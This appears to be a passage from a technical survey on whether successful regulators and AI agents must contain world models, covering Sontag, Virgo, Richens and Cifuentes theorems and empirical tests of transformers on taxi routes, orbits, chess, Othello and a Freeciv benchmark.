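Sontag concludes that the equations can be rewritten to split the system into two parts, one of which has y as its only input. When y is zero, this part can reproduce every signal in the class. Unlike the internal model principle of Wonham and Francis, the theorem does not require regulation to survive changes in the plant, or anyone to decide beforehand which part of the system is the controller. Both would be hard to establish in biology, which Sontag had in mind.

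For linear systems the proof is a polynomial division. Take the oscillator controller described at the start. Dividing the denominator of its transfer function from disturbance to error by the numerator, s² + ω², gives

s³ + s² + (ω² + g)s + ω² = (s + 1)(s² + ω²) + gs

The quotient, s + 1, is the plant. The remainder divided by the numerator, gs/(s² + ω²), is the feedback part, which is the oscillator controller. Likewise, any linear system that regulates against all the exosystem's signals must have a zero at each of the exosystem's eigenvalues, and the division turns these zeros into a feedback subsystem that can generate the signals.

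In a published model of *E. coli*, Sontag finds that the total concentration of bound and unbound receptors changes at a rate equal to the output, so the total is an integrator.

The adaptive regulator already has the form that Sontag describes. The outside world affects its filter state η and coefficients Ψ̂ only through e. When e is zero, Ψ̂ stays constant and η runs freely, so with suitable starting values Ψ̂η can be any sum of two sinusoids. Together, η and Ψ̂ form an internal model of the whole class. This holds whether a run ends at (10, 9) or at (5, 4), because the theorem concerns the signals the subsystem could generate, not the coefficients it has reached.

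A system that succeeds against a single signal need not contain such a subsystem. For example,

dx/dt = −x + d − 1

brings x to zero when the disturbance d is 1, but for d = 2 it settles at x = 1. It contains no integrator, only a fixed number that happens to match one disturbance. A single test is worth more if the system is strictly linear with constant coefficients, because success against sin t then carries over to every sinusoid at 1 rad/s, though not to other frequencies.

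### Models that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that also covers agents with no apparent model. The agent's internal state determines its action and updates with every sensor reading. Agent and environment are deterministic and move in discrete steps. An observer selects a "good set" of joint states of agent and environment, for example all those where the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty regulating set, a set of joint states that the coupled system never leaves once inside.

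The agent has a model if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that change consistently with its sensor readings. A belief here is a set of environment states that the agent supposedly considers possible. Given a regulating set, an observer can assign to each agent state x the belief containing every environment state y for which the pair (x, y) is in the regulating set. If the system starts in the regulating set, it stays there, so the agent's belief always includes the true environment state.

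These models can contain almost no information, however. Suppose the room stays between 19 and 25 °C by itself, and the agent has a single internal state in which it does nothing. It always believes that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues accept this as a trivial model, which is how they explain the apparent counterexamples.

The interpretation also cannot distinguish right coefficients from wrong ones. In a sampled version of the running example, the controller's coefficients are frozen at (10, 9), the error is zero and the second oscillator is at rest. An observer can pair each filter state with the matching state of the 1 rad/s oscillator and with a silent oscillator at 2 rad/s. All of these beliefs are true, although the coefficients describe a frequency of 3 rad/s. The value of 2 rad/s comes from the observer, who wrote down the equations of the environment. Virgo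 and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself".

### Are the definitions too permissive?

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definitions of "internal model" in both the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle are so loose that they apply to systems that do not use one. On this view, the theorems are not evidence that an agent needs a model. A real model would have to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent would have to be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

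The objection is correct for Conant and Ashby, whose definition of a model admits a constant action. The internal model principle is easier to defend, at least for the regulators considered here. When the error is zero, the adaptive regulator's entire control signal is Ψ̂η, its estimate of the required input, and disconnecting that estimate brings the error back. The estimate represents something outside the controller and guides the control, so it meets both of Thobani's conditions. An integrator that cancels a constant load is a weaker case, since its only prediction is that the load will not change.

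This defence covers only the required input. Inferring how the environment would behave in situations that have not occurred requires a theorem with a stricter definition.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Anyone who has these probabilities can simulate the environment under any course of action.

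The theorems assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities do not change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state. It is a goal-conditioned policy, a deterministic rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action.

The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Several of these can form a sequence, whose length is called its depth. A composite goal offers the agent a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may succeed either by completing a fixed series of repair steps or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

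The premise about competence is a regret bound. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest achievable P(success)

An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, while any agent satisfies the condition for δ = 1. If the best possible policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's architecture or training, and do not assume that it is rational in the sense of decision theory.

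### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

To estimate one transition probability p = P(s′|s, a), a questioner gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- begin with action A, then try a in state s on N occasions and arrive in s′ at most k times
- begin with action B, then do the same but arrive in s′ more than k times

A and B are any two different actions, used only to show which alternative the agent has chosen. The goal has depth 2N + 1. Because the agent can always get back to s, the number of arrivals X in N tries has a binomial distribution. The best possible chance of success is P(X ≤ k) after action A and P(X > k) after action B.

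An optimal agent picks the more likely alternative. As k rises from 0, the agent switches from B to A when k reaches the median of X, which is close to Np. The questioner needs to see only the agent's first action for each k, and estimates p by dividing the value of k at the switch by N.

With p = 0.3 and N = 10, the regret bound permits these first actions:

| k | P(X ≤ k) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
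|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0.383 | B | B | A or B |
| 3 | 0.650 | A | A | A or B |
| 4 | 0.850 | A | A | A |

An agent with δ = 0.2 may choose the less likely alternative only if it is at least 0.8 times as likely as the other. That never happens in this table, so the agent switches at k = 3 and the estimate is 0.3, just as for an optimal agent. With δ = 0.5, the agent can switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If N rises to 100, the same agent has to switch between k = 28 and k = 32, so the error is at most 0.02.

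For goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the example with δ = 0.5, this gives 0.20 for N = 10 and 0.065 for N = 100, looser than the exact calculation. For any fixed δ below 1, the error tends to zero as the depth grows. Even an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best success rate on goals of depth 2,001 determines p = 0.3 to within 0.046. The agent has to meet the regret bound only on the goals the procedure uses, a small part of all goals of that depth.

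Rare transitions are the hardest to infer from an agent's choices. With N = 10, an optimal agent chooses A even at k = 0 whenever p is below 0.067, so its choices are the same for p = 0.06 and p = 0. For p = 0.001, its choices do not differ from those for p = 0 until N reaches 693. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited depth or some regret need not have learned all the unlikely transitions.

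### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that none exists for an agent whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Such an agent can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to reach the desired states. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or with 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove the result using an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so a given set of choices is compatible with any value of p from 0 to 1.

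Such an agent needs only a ranking of actions, much as minimum-variance control needs only a ratio of coefficients. In the long sequences a ranking is not enough, because the agent has to weigh the chances of different numbers of arrivals against one another.

### What the agent contains

Richens and colleagues show that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the policy. They do not claim that the agent uses them, for example to plan, or that it stores them in any recognisable form. An enormous table that lists a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. The recovered model makes predictions about the environment, so Thobani's first condition is met, but the second remains open.

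The model also omits some causal knowledge. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities usually do not show which affects the other, and an agent can be optimal on every goal without knowing this. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent needs this knowledge if it has to adapt to a large enough set of changes in the environment itself.

The procedure can also recover a false model. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong, the same questions reveal the probabilities it believes, with the same error bound. Only the premise that the agent actually succeeds connects the recovered model to the real environment.

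Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. After 10,000 steps, the recovered probabilities had a mean error of 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10, 0.034 with depth 50 and 0.031 with depth 600. After 500 steps, the error stayed between 0.155 and 0.171 at every depth. Deeper goals apparently reduce the error only until the errors in the agent's own model dominate.

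Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the recovery procedure still worked on average. However, every agent planned with an explicit model it had learned, so the experiment tests the recovery procedure and is not evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The limit is necessary for this method because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives, and then does its best, always achieves at least half the highest success rate, even though its choices contain no information about p.

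Below the limit, a random agent still has to favour the likelier alternative if its probability is high enough, which for δ = 0.2 means above 0.625. In the example with N = 10, P(X > 2) is 0.617, so the agent may favour either alternative at k = 2, where a deterministic agent had to choose B. Randomness makes the estimate less precise, but the error still tends to zero as N grows.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are sufficient. The agent chooses between r consecutive arrivals in s′ and m consecutive failures, which have probabilities pʳ and (1 − p)ᵐ. For p = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers six failures to two arrivals (0.118 against 0.09), but two arrivals to seven failures (0.09 against 0.082). These two choices place p between 0.295 and 0.318, whereas the switching point in the earlier procedure with N = 10 only places it between 0.259 and 0.355.

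The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. An agent that moves at random will eventually return to s and try a as often as the goal requires, so its only decision is the first action, which requires knowing only which alternative is likelier. This works because the goals refer to the real states, which the agent may be unable to recognise, and because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

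If the goals refer to observations instead, the conclusion can fail. When every state produces the same observation, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. The silent oscillator is a similar case. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the questioner can recreate earlier histories by restarting the environment. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a predictive model of its observations, and imperfect restarts add only a small, bounded error.

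### Comparing the premises

| Result | What has to succeed | What counts as a model | How accurate it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | a regulator that sees the state, minimises entropy and avoids needless randomness | the action is a function of the state | not at all; the function can be constant |
| Wentworth | an optimal regulator with limited memory, on tasks that separate all relevant beliefs | a stored summary equivalent to P(S\|X) | exact, as far as the data allow |
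| Sontag | a system that detects changes in its input, against every signal in a class | a subsystem able to generate every signal in the class | exact for the class, though current coefficients may be wrong |
| Virgo and colleagues | any agent that can stay inside the good set | beliefs that an observer can attribute consistently | never false, but possibly trivial |
| Richens and colleagues | a deterministic agent that sees the state, with δ below 1 on deep goals | transition probabilities recoverable from the policy | error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n |
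| Cifuentes | as above, but random choices and hidden states allowed, with δ below 1/2 | the same, for goals about real states | error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n |
| Goyal and Yadav | an optimal agent on a rich class of goals, with restarts | a predictive model of observations | small, bounded error if restarts are imperfect |

The theorems that guarantee an accurate model all require success on a rich class of signals, tasks or goals. This requirement resembles persistence of excitation, under which every change in the coefficients affects the model's output. Wentworth's condition on tasks has the same logical form, since any two different beliefs must lead to different actions on at least one task.

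For linear regulators with fixed coefficients, success on one persistently exciting signal is equivalent to success on Sontag's whole class. If both frequencies of the running example are active in a signal, the estimated polynomial needs the same roots for zero error on that signal as for zero error on every signal the exosystem could produce.

Requiring success over a range of goals is only analogous to requiring persistent excitation (PE) of signals. PE is a property of signals that actually occur, whereas the regret bound also covers goals that nobody has given the agent. PE also does not imply success, since an under-modelled regulator can satisfy it and still fail. Richens and colleagues assume success over the whole range of goals, and their theorem does not explain how an agent would learn enough to achieve it.

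The amplitude of a weak sinusoid and the probability of a rare transition do not correspond closely. The time needed to identify a sinusoid of amplitude ε grows as 1/ε², while the number of tries needed to notice a transition of probability p grows as 1/p, and no known result converts one into the other. A regulator that only holds one error at zero has a single goal, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to it, however well it performs.

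## Testing whether a successful AI system holds an accurate world model

The theorem on general agents assumes near-optimal success on a large class of goals, but evaluators only see an AI system succeed on the tasks they have tried. To find out whether the system has an accurate world model, they have to test the model separately from the success. This takes six steps:

1. State which features of the world the system supposedly models.
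2. List the conditions under which it has succeeded.
3. Name other internal models that would have succeeded equally well under those conditions.
4. Find new conditions under which these rivals would behave differently, and test the system there.
5. Look for the model inside the system, and alter it there to see whether the behaviour changes.
6. Limit the conclusion to the features and conditions that the tests varied.

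Published experiments illustrate all six steps, although most of them use small networks trained on a single game or a single city.

### Recent language models in a simulated world

The newest experiment does use large language models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven of them on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations run by the computer expand, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. The language models do not play. They read a text report of the game so far and answer questions of three kinds:

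- forecasts, such as the size of a treasury at a later turn
- hidden settings, such as which civilization is the most aggressive or how often disasters strike
- the effects of an edit to the game, such as a change to a treasury or to a civilization's personality

The researchers can check the answers to all three because the game engine records the hidden settings and they can restart a saved game with and without an edit. In the table, zero means no better than extending the current trend for forecasts, guessing for traits and directions, or predicting that the edit changes nothing for sizes.

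| | Forecasts | Hidden traits | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

GLM-5.3 forecasts quantities better than the other ten models but ranks hidden traits no better than chance. All eleven score below zero on the size of effects because their forecasts change too much after edits to the game. Placebo edits, which make no relevant difference to the game, changed the forecasts about as much as real edits did.

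The low scores do not show that the models cannot represent such a world. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly doubled its score for directions when it had tools and a manual with the game's rules and regularities from 447 other games. Its low score seems to have come mostly from not knowing this particular game, which the researchers had modified so that personality traits would matter. To limit costs, they gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only a tenth of the questions, at medium reasoning effort.

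Li and colleagues also had four of the models advise another AI player. Compared with having the player review its own plans, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the player's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, respectively. Advice from Kimi K3, the best forecaster of the four, lowered it by 0.66 points. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the results fit the idea that good advice depends on more than forecasting.

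### What the model should capture, and where the system has succeeded

A claim such as "the network understands Manhattan" is too vague to test. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a precise version of it in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on directions for taxi rides. Each training sequence contains a start, a destination and the compass direction of every turn. The relevant feature is the street map, a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. At each point of a ride, this graph determines which turns are legal and which routes still lead to the destination.

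A claim about a world model can also concern an environment's rules instead of a map. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and AI models explore 43 small grid worlds without a goal. Both then had to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, or plan a way to reach a target. The answers depend on how the whole environment works, which one successful run may not reveal. The 517 human participants did substantially better than the five frontier models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explore the environment and update their beliefs.

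The second step is to list the conditions under which the system succeeded. In the taxi study, one network trained on the shortest routes between pickup and drop-off points, another on the shortest routes after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and a third on random walks through the city. All three produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new pairs of start and destination, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Two conditions of these successes are easy to overlook. Every route had fewer than 100 turns, and the network chose every turn itself.

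### Naming the rivals

A system can have a high success rate without an accurate world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a variant of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until all are full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, more than 99 per cent of board states have no full column, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random nearly always makes a legal move.

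Tests of single moves cannot show that this program lacks an accurate world model. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which holds 990 disks on one and 980 on the other. The same moves are legal on both boards until each receives ten more disks in that column. The next disk there is illegal on the first board but legal on the second.

Newton's laws and Kepler's older description of orbits are a more realistic pair of rivals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999). On their figures, repeating each planet's last position would account for about 99.8 per cent of the variation within an orbit. Newton's laws would produce predictions as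 accurate as the transformer's by computing the force on the planet and from that its next position, and Kepler's description would do so by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing along it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of both Kepler's and Newton's models in transformers that differed in how many past positions they received. When a network received only two positions, they could read the gravitational force from it almost perfectly (R² of 0.999) and the parameters of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the R² was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The networks with more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so an evaluator who compared only predictions would have preferred the networks from which Newton's force was harder to read.

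For an undisturbed planet, Newton's laws and an ellipse fitted to past positions give the same predictions. If a push raises the speed of a planet on a circular orbit by 10 per cent, Newton's laws put it 1.53 times as far from the sun half an orbit later, while an ellipse fitted to its positions before the push still puts it at its original distance. Such a push distinguishes the two models, much as a disturbance at 2 rad/s distinguishes the regulator's estimates (5, 4) and (10, 9). Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's law would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

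### Testing where the rivals differ

In the taxi study, a network could succeed with a coherent map or with many fragments of routes that do not fit together. Vafa and colleagues used two measures to distinguish these cases. For the first, they took pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with the right map should accept the same continuations after both. For the second, they took pairs of routes that lead to different situations, identified the continuations that are legal after only one route, and counted how many of these the network also accepted after only that route.

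They also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a valid route to the destination.

| Training routes | Same situation recognised | Different situations told apart | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
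| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The three networks perform almost equally well without detours, but when detours occur at one turn in ten, the first two nearly always fail and the third is unaffected.

The first measure is strict because it depends on a threshold. A network "accepts" a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1 per cent, so a small change in probability near that limit can count as a failure. The random-walk network also ranks first on the detours, which need no threshold.

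Even that network does not have a coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map its routes implied, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. They also inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the incoherence.

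In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues changed the network's task rather than disturbing the planets. They fine-tuned it to output forces, meaning that they trained it further on a small amount of data. A network that already represents masses and distances should learn this quickly. But after training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, this network predicted the rest poorly.

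They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the data did not cause the failure.

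Liu and colleagues trace part of this failure to the way the network received its data. The orbit study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could hardly compute distances or forces. Continuous coordinates and some noise in the training data improved predictions, but Newton's law appeared only when Liu and colleagues also reduced the number of past positions the network could use. The orbit study therefore tested one network with one encoding, and does not show that transformers cannot learn Newton's law.

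Sometimes an evaluator has to search for the conditions that expose a wrong model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this for 24 chess networks trained only on lists of moves. The twelve with the largest training sets chose legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. An adversary then played legal moves against each network, choosing those after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against this adversary, most networks made an illegal move in nearly every game.

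A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust when games began with openings from its training data, making an illegal move in about 39 per cent of them. When games began with 60 random legal moves, the figure was 86 per cent.

Simulated environments allow an even more direct comparison. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) sets the real environment and the learned model to the same state, applies the same actions to both, and compares the outcomes. Goyal and Yadav report that an evaluator needs exponentially fewer trials when they accept a situation close to the desired one instead of recreating the exact history.

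### Looking inside and intervening

The tests so far compare inputs with outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such behavioural methods as fast, inexpensive and scalable, but they cannot show which internal information produced an answer. For that, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that read some feature of the world from a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally).

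The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on move lists from the board game Othello. It was given neither the rules nor a view of the board, yet over 99 per cent of its moves were legal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes could recover the full board from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations to flip a piece on the decoded board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The intervention matters because a probe alone shows only that the information is present, and a powerful probe may compute the board itself.

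The first probes were nonlinear, which made that worry more serious. Later researchers found that a linear probe was enough if it classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and that editing the network along the probe's directions changed its moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports similar linear representations even in a single-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all seven represented the board in very similar ways, which the researchers consider much stronger evidence for a board model.

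Other work limits what these results imply. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested two of the original Othello networks. The one trained on synthetic games distinguished positions well and kept making legal moves after detours. The one trained on championship games usually failed to identify when two openings led to the same board, and it failed to keep making legal moves as soon as detours were introduced. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board. The output boards often contained errors but still had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not necessarily all of it.

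These findings are compatible with the editing experiments. If flipping a piece changes the predicted moves, the network uses information about that piece. This does not show that its representation of the whole board is accurate or that it would use that representation for another task. In the taxi study, a probe identified the current intersection in 91 per cent of cases, yet the same network failed when a few detours were added.

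In chess, Balogh and Jelasity found accurate information that seems to have little influence on the moves. They attacked the network trained on human games by choosing positions where the probe decoded the board incorrectly. In 81 per cent of the cases where this provoked an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the decoded board, so a wrong board could not explain the mistake. They also found that the directions in activation space that matter for the probe are almost at right angles to those that matter for the next move. This is weaker evidence, because most pairs of directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Editing the decoded board, as the Othello researchers did, would be a more direct test.

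### How far a result reaches

The tests of the random-walk taxi network support the conclusion that it finds valid routes of fewer than 100 turns in Manhattan, even if random legal turns replace half of its choices. When they replace 75 per cent, it succeeds only 74 per cent of the time. This falls to 51 per cent if the replacements are the legal turns to which it assigns the lowest probability. These results are not enough to conclude that the network has a map of Manhattan.

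The method in *Dual-Frontier* (2026) is even narrower in scope. It tests whether the evidence supports a predictor's comparison of two proposed behaviours, and does not certify the world model as a whole. This suits an agent that only needs to know which of two plans is better. *Dual-Frontier* also proves that observing a failure need not reveal whether the predictor or the rule for choosing actions caused it.

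Conclusions from negative results also need limits. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions along a planet's path and the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. They did this for five solar systems, and most of the answers were poor. But the prompt did not say that the values were forces, and the models may have failed to recognise them. The result therefore does not show that the models lacked Newton's law.

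### The case for trusting broad success

Most of these failures come from small networks that learned one kind of sequence. A frontier language model trains on text about physics, streets, games and many other subjects, and people use it for thousands of unrelated tasks. Those who infer an accurate world model from a system's success can argue that this breadth supplies the variety the small networks lacked. A collection of separate tricks might be enough to find shortest routes, but it would have to grow with every new task, whereas one accurate model could serve many of them.

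The experiments offer some support. All three taxi networks learned from the same city, and the one trained on the most varied routes did best by far. Learning Othello also helped networks answer new questions about the board. After fine-tuning, a transformer first trained to predict moves could tell which colour had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, against 75 per cent for one without that training. In chess, larger training sets reliably made networks harder to fool. Overall scores in *CivWorldBench* also correlate with results on forecasts of real events, which suggests that the skills it measures are not specific to one game.

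Success on many tests also eliminates rival models quickly if the tests are independent. A wrong internal model with an even chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would pass all 20 about once in a million attempts. On this view, an evaluator who insists that some untested rival might remain is asking for a certainty that no science provides.

But the calculation fails if all the tests share a condition. The chess networks learned from games of up to 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks suddenly became very unreliable once a game went past that. A million more tests on shorter games would not have revealed this, because a model that is wrong only after move 150 would pass them all.

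Training data also has to be varied enough for the size of the world it covers. The taxi problem has about 21 million combinations of current intersection and destination, and the random walks contained 4.7 billion tokens, or more than 200 for each combination. Chess has vastly more positions. A chess network trained on 10 million random games still made an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against the strongest adversary, so random training alone did not make it as reliable as the taxi network.

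Broadly trained language models also show a gap between task success and an accurate world model. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people when the clues determined the arrangement. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues in only 21 per cent of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 showed a similar gap in *CivWorldBench* between forecasting and knowledge of hidden settings. Broad success makes an accurate model more probable for the features that the tasks vary, but it does not limit what the system would do under conditions that neither the tasks nor the training included.

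### Where the comparison with regulators fails

An engineer can calculate every estimate that gives a regulator zero error, such as the line of coefficient pairs in the running example, and find where they differ. Nobody can yet do this for a neural network with millions of parameters, so an evaluator can test only the rival world models that someone has thought of. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method, which needs a proposed world model to test against and cannot discover the one a network has.

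A linear regulator that achieves zero error for one sinusoid also achieves it for every other sinusoid at the same frequency. A neural network is nonlinear and offers no comparable guarantee. The chess network that did well after familiar openings failed much more often after random ones, although the rules were the same.

A network's parameters are also harder to interpret. Swapping two units within a layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Ten such units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's behavior. Two networks can therefore have very different parameters and the same world model. As with a regulator's redundant coefficients, comparing predictions is safer than comparing parameters.

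Finally, training can favour some solutions over others. In a regulator this preference is often predictable, as with the gradient estimator that stops at the nearest point on the line. If training favoured accurate models, success would be stronger evidence of an accurate model than the number of possible rivals suggests. But training can also favour inaccurate models. In the orbit experiments of Liu and colleagues, networks given long histories tended to model ellipses, while those given short histories tended to model forces. The researchers learned this only by training the networks and examining their internals.
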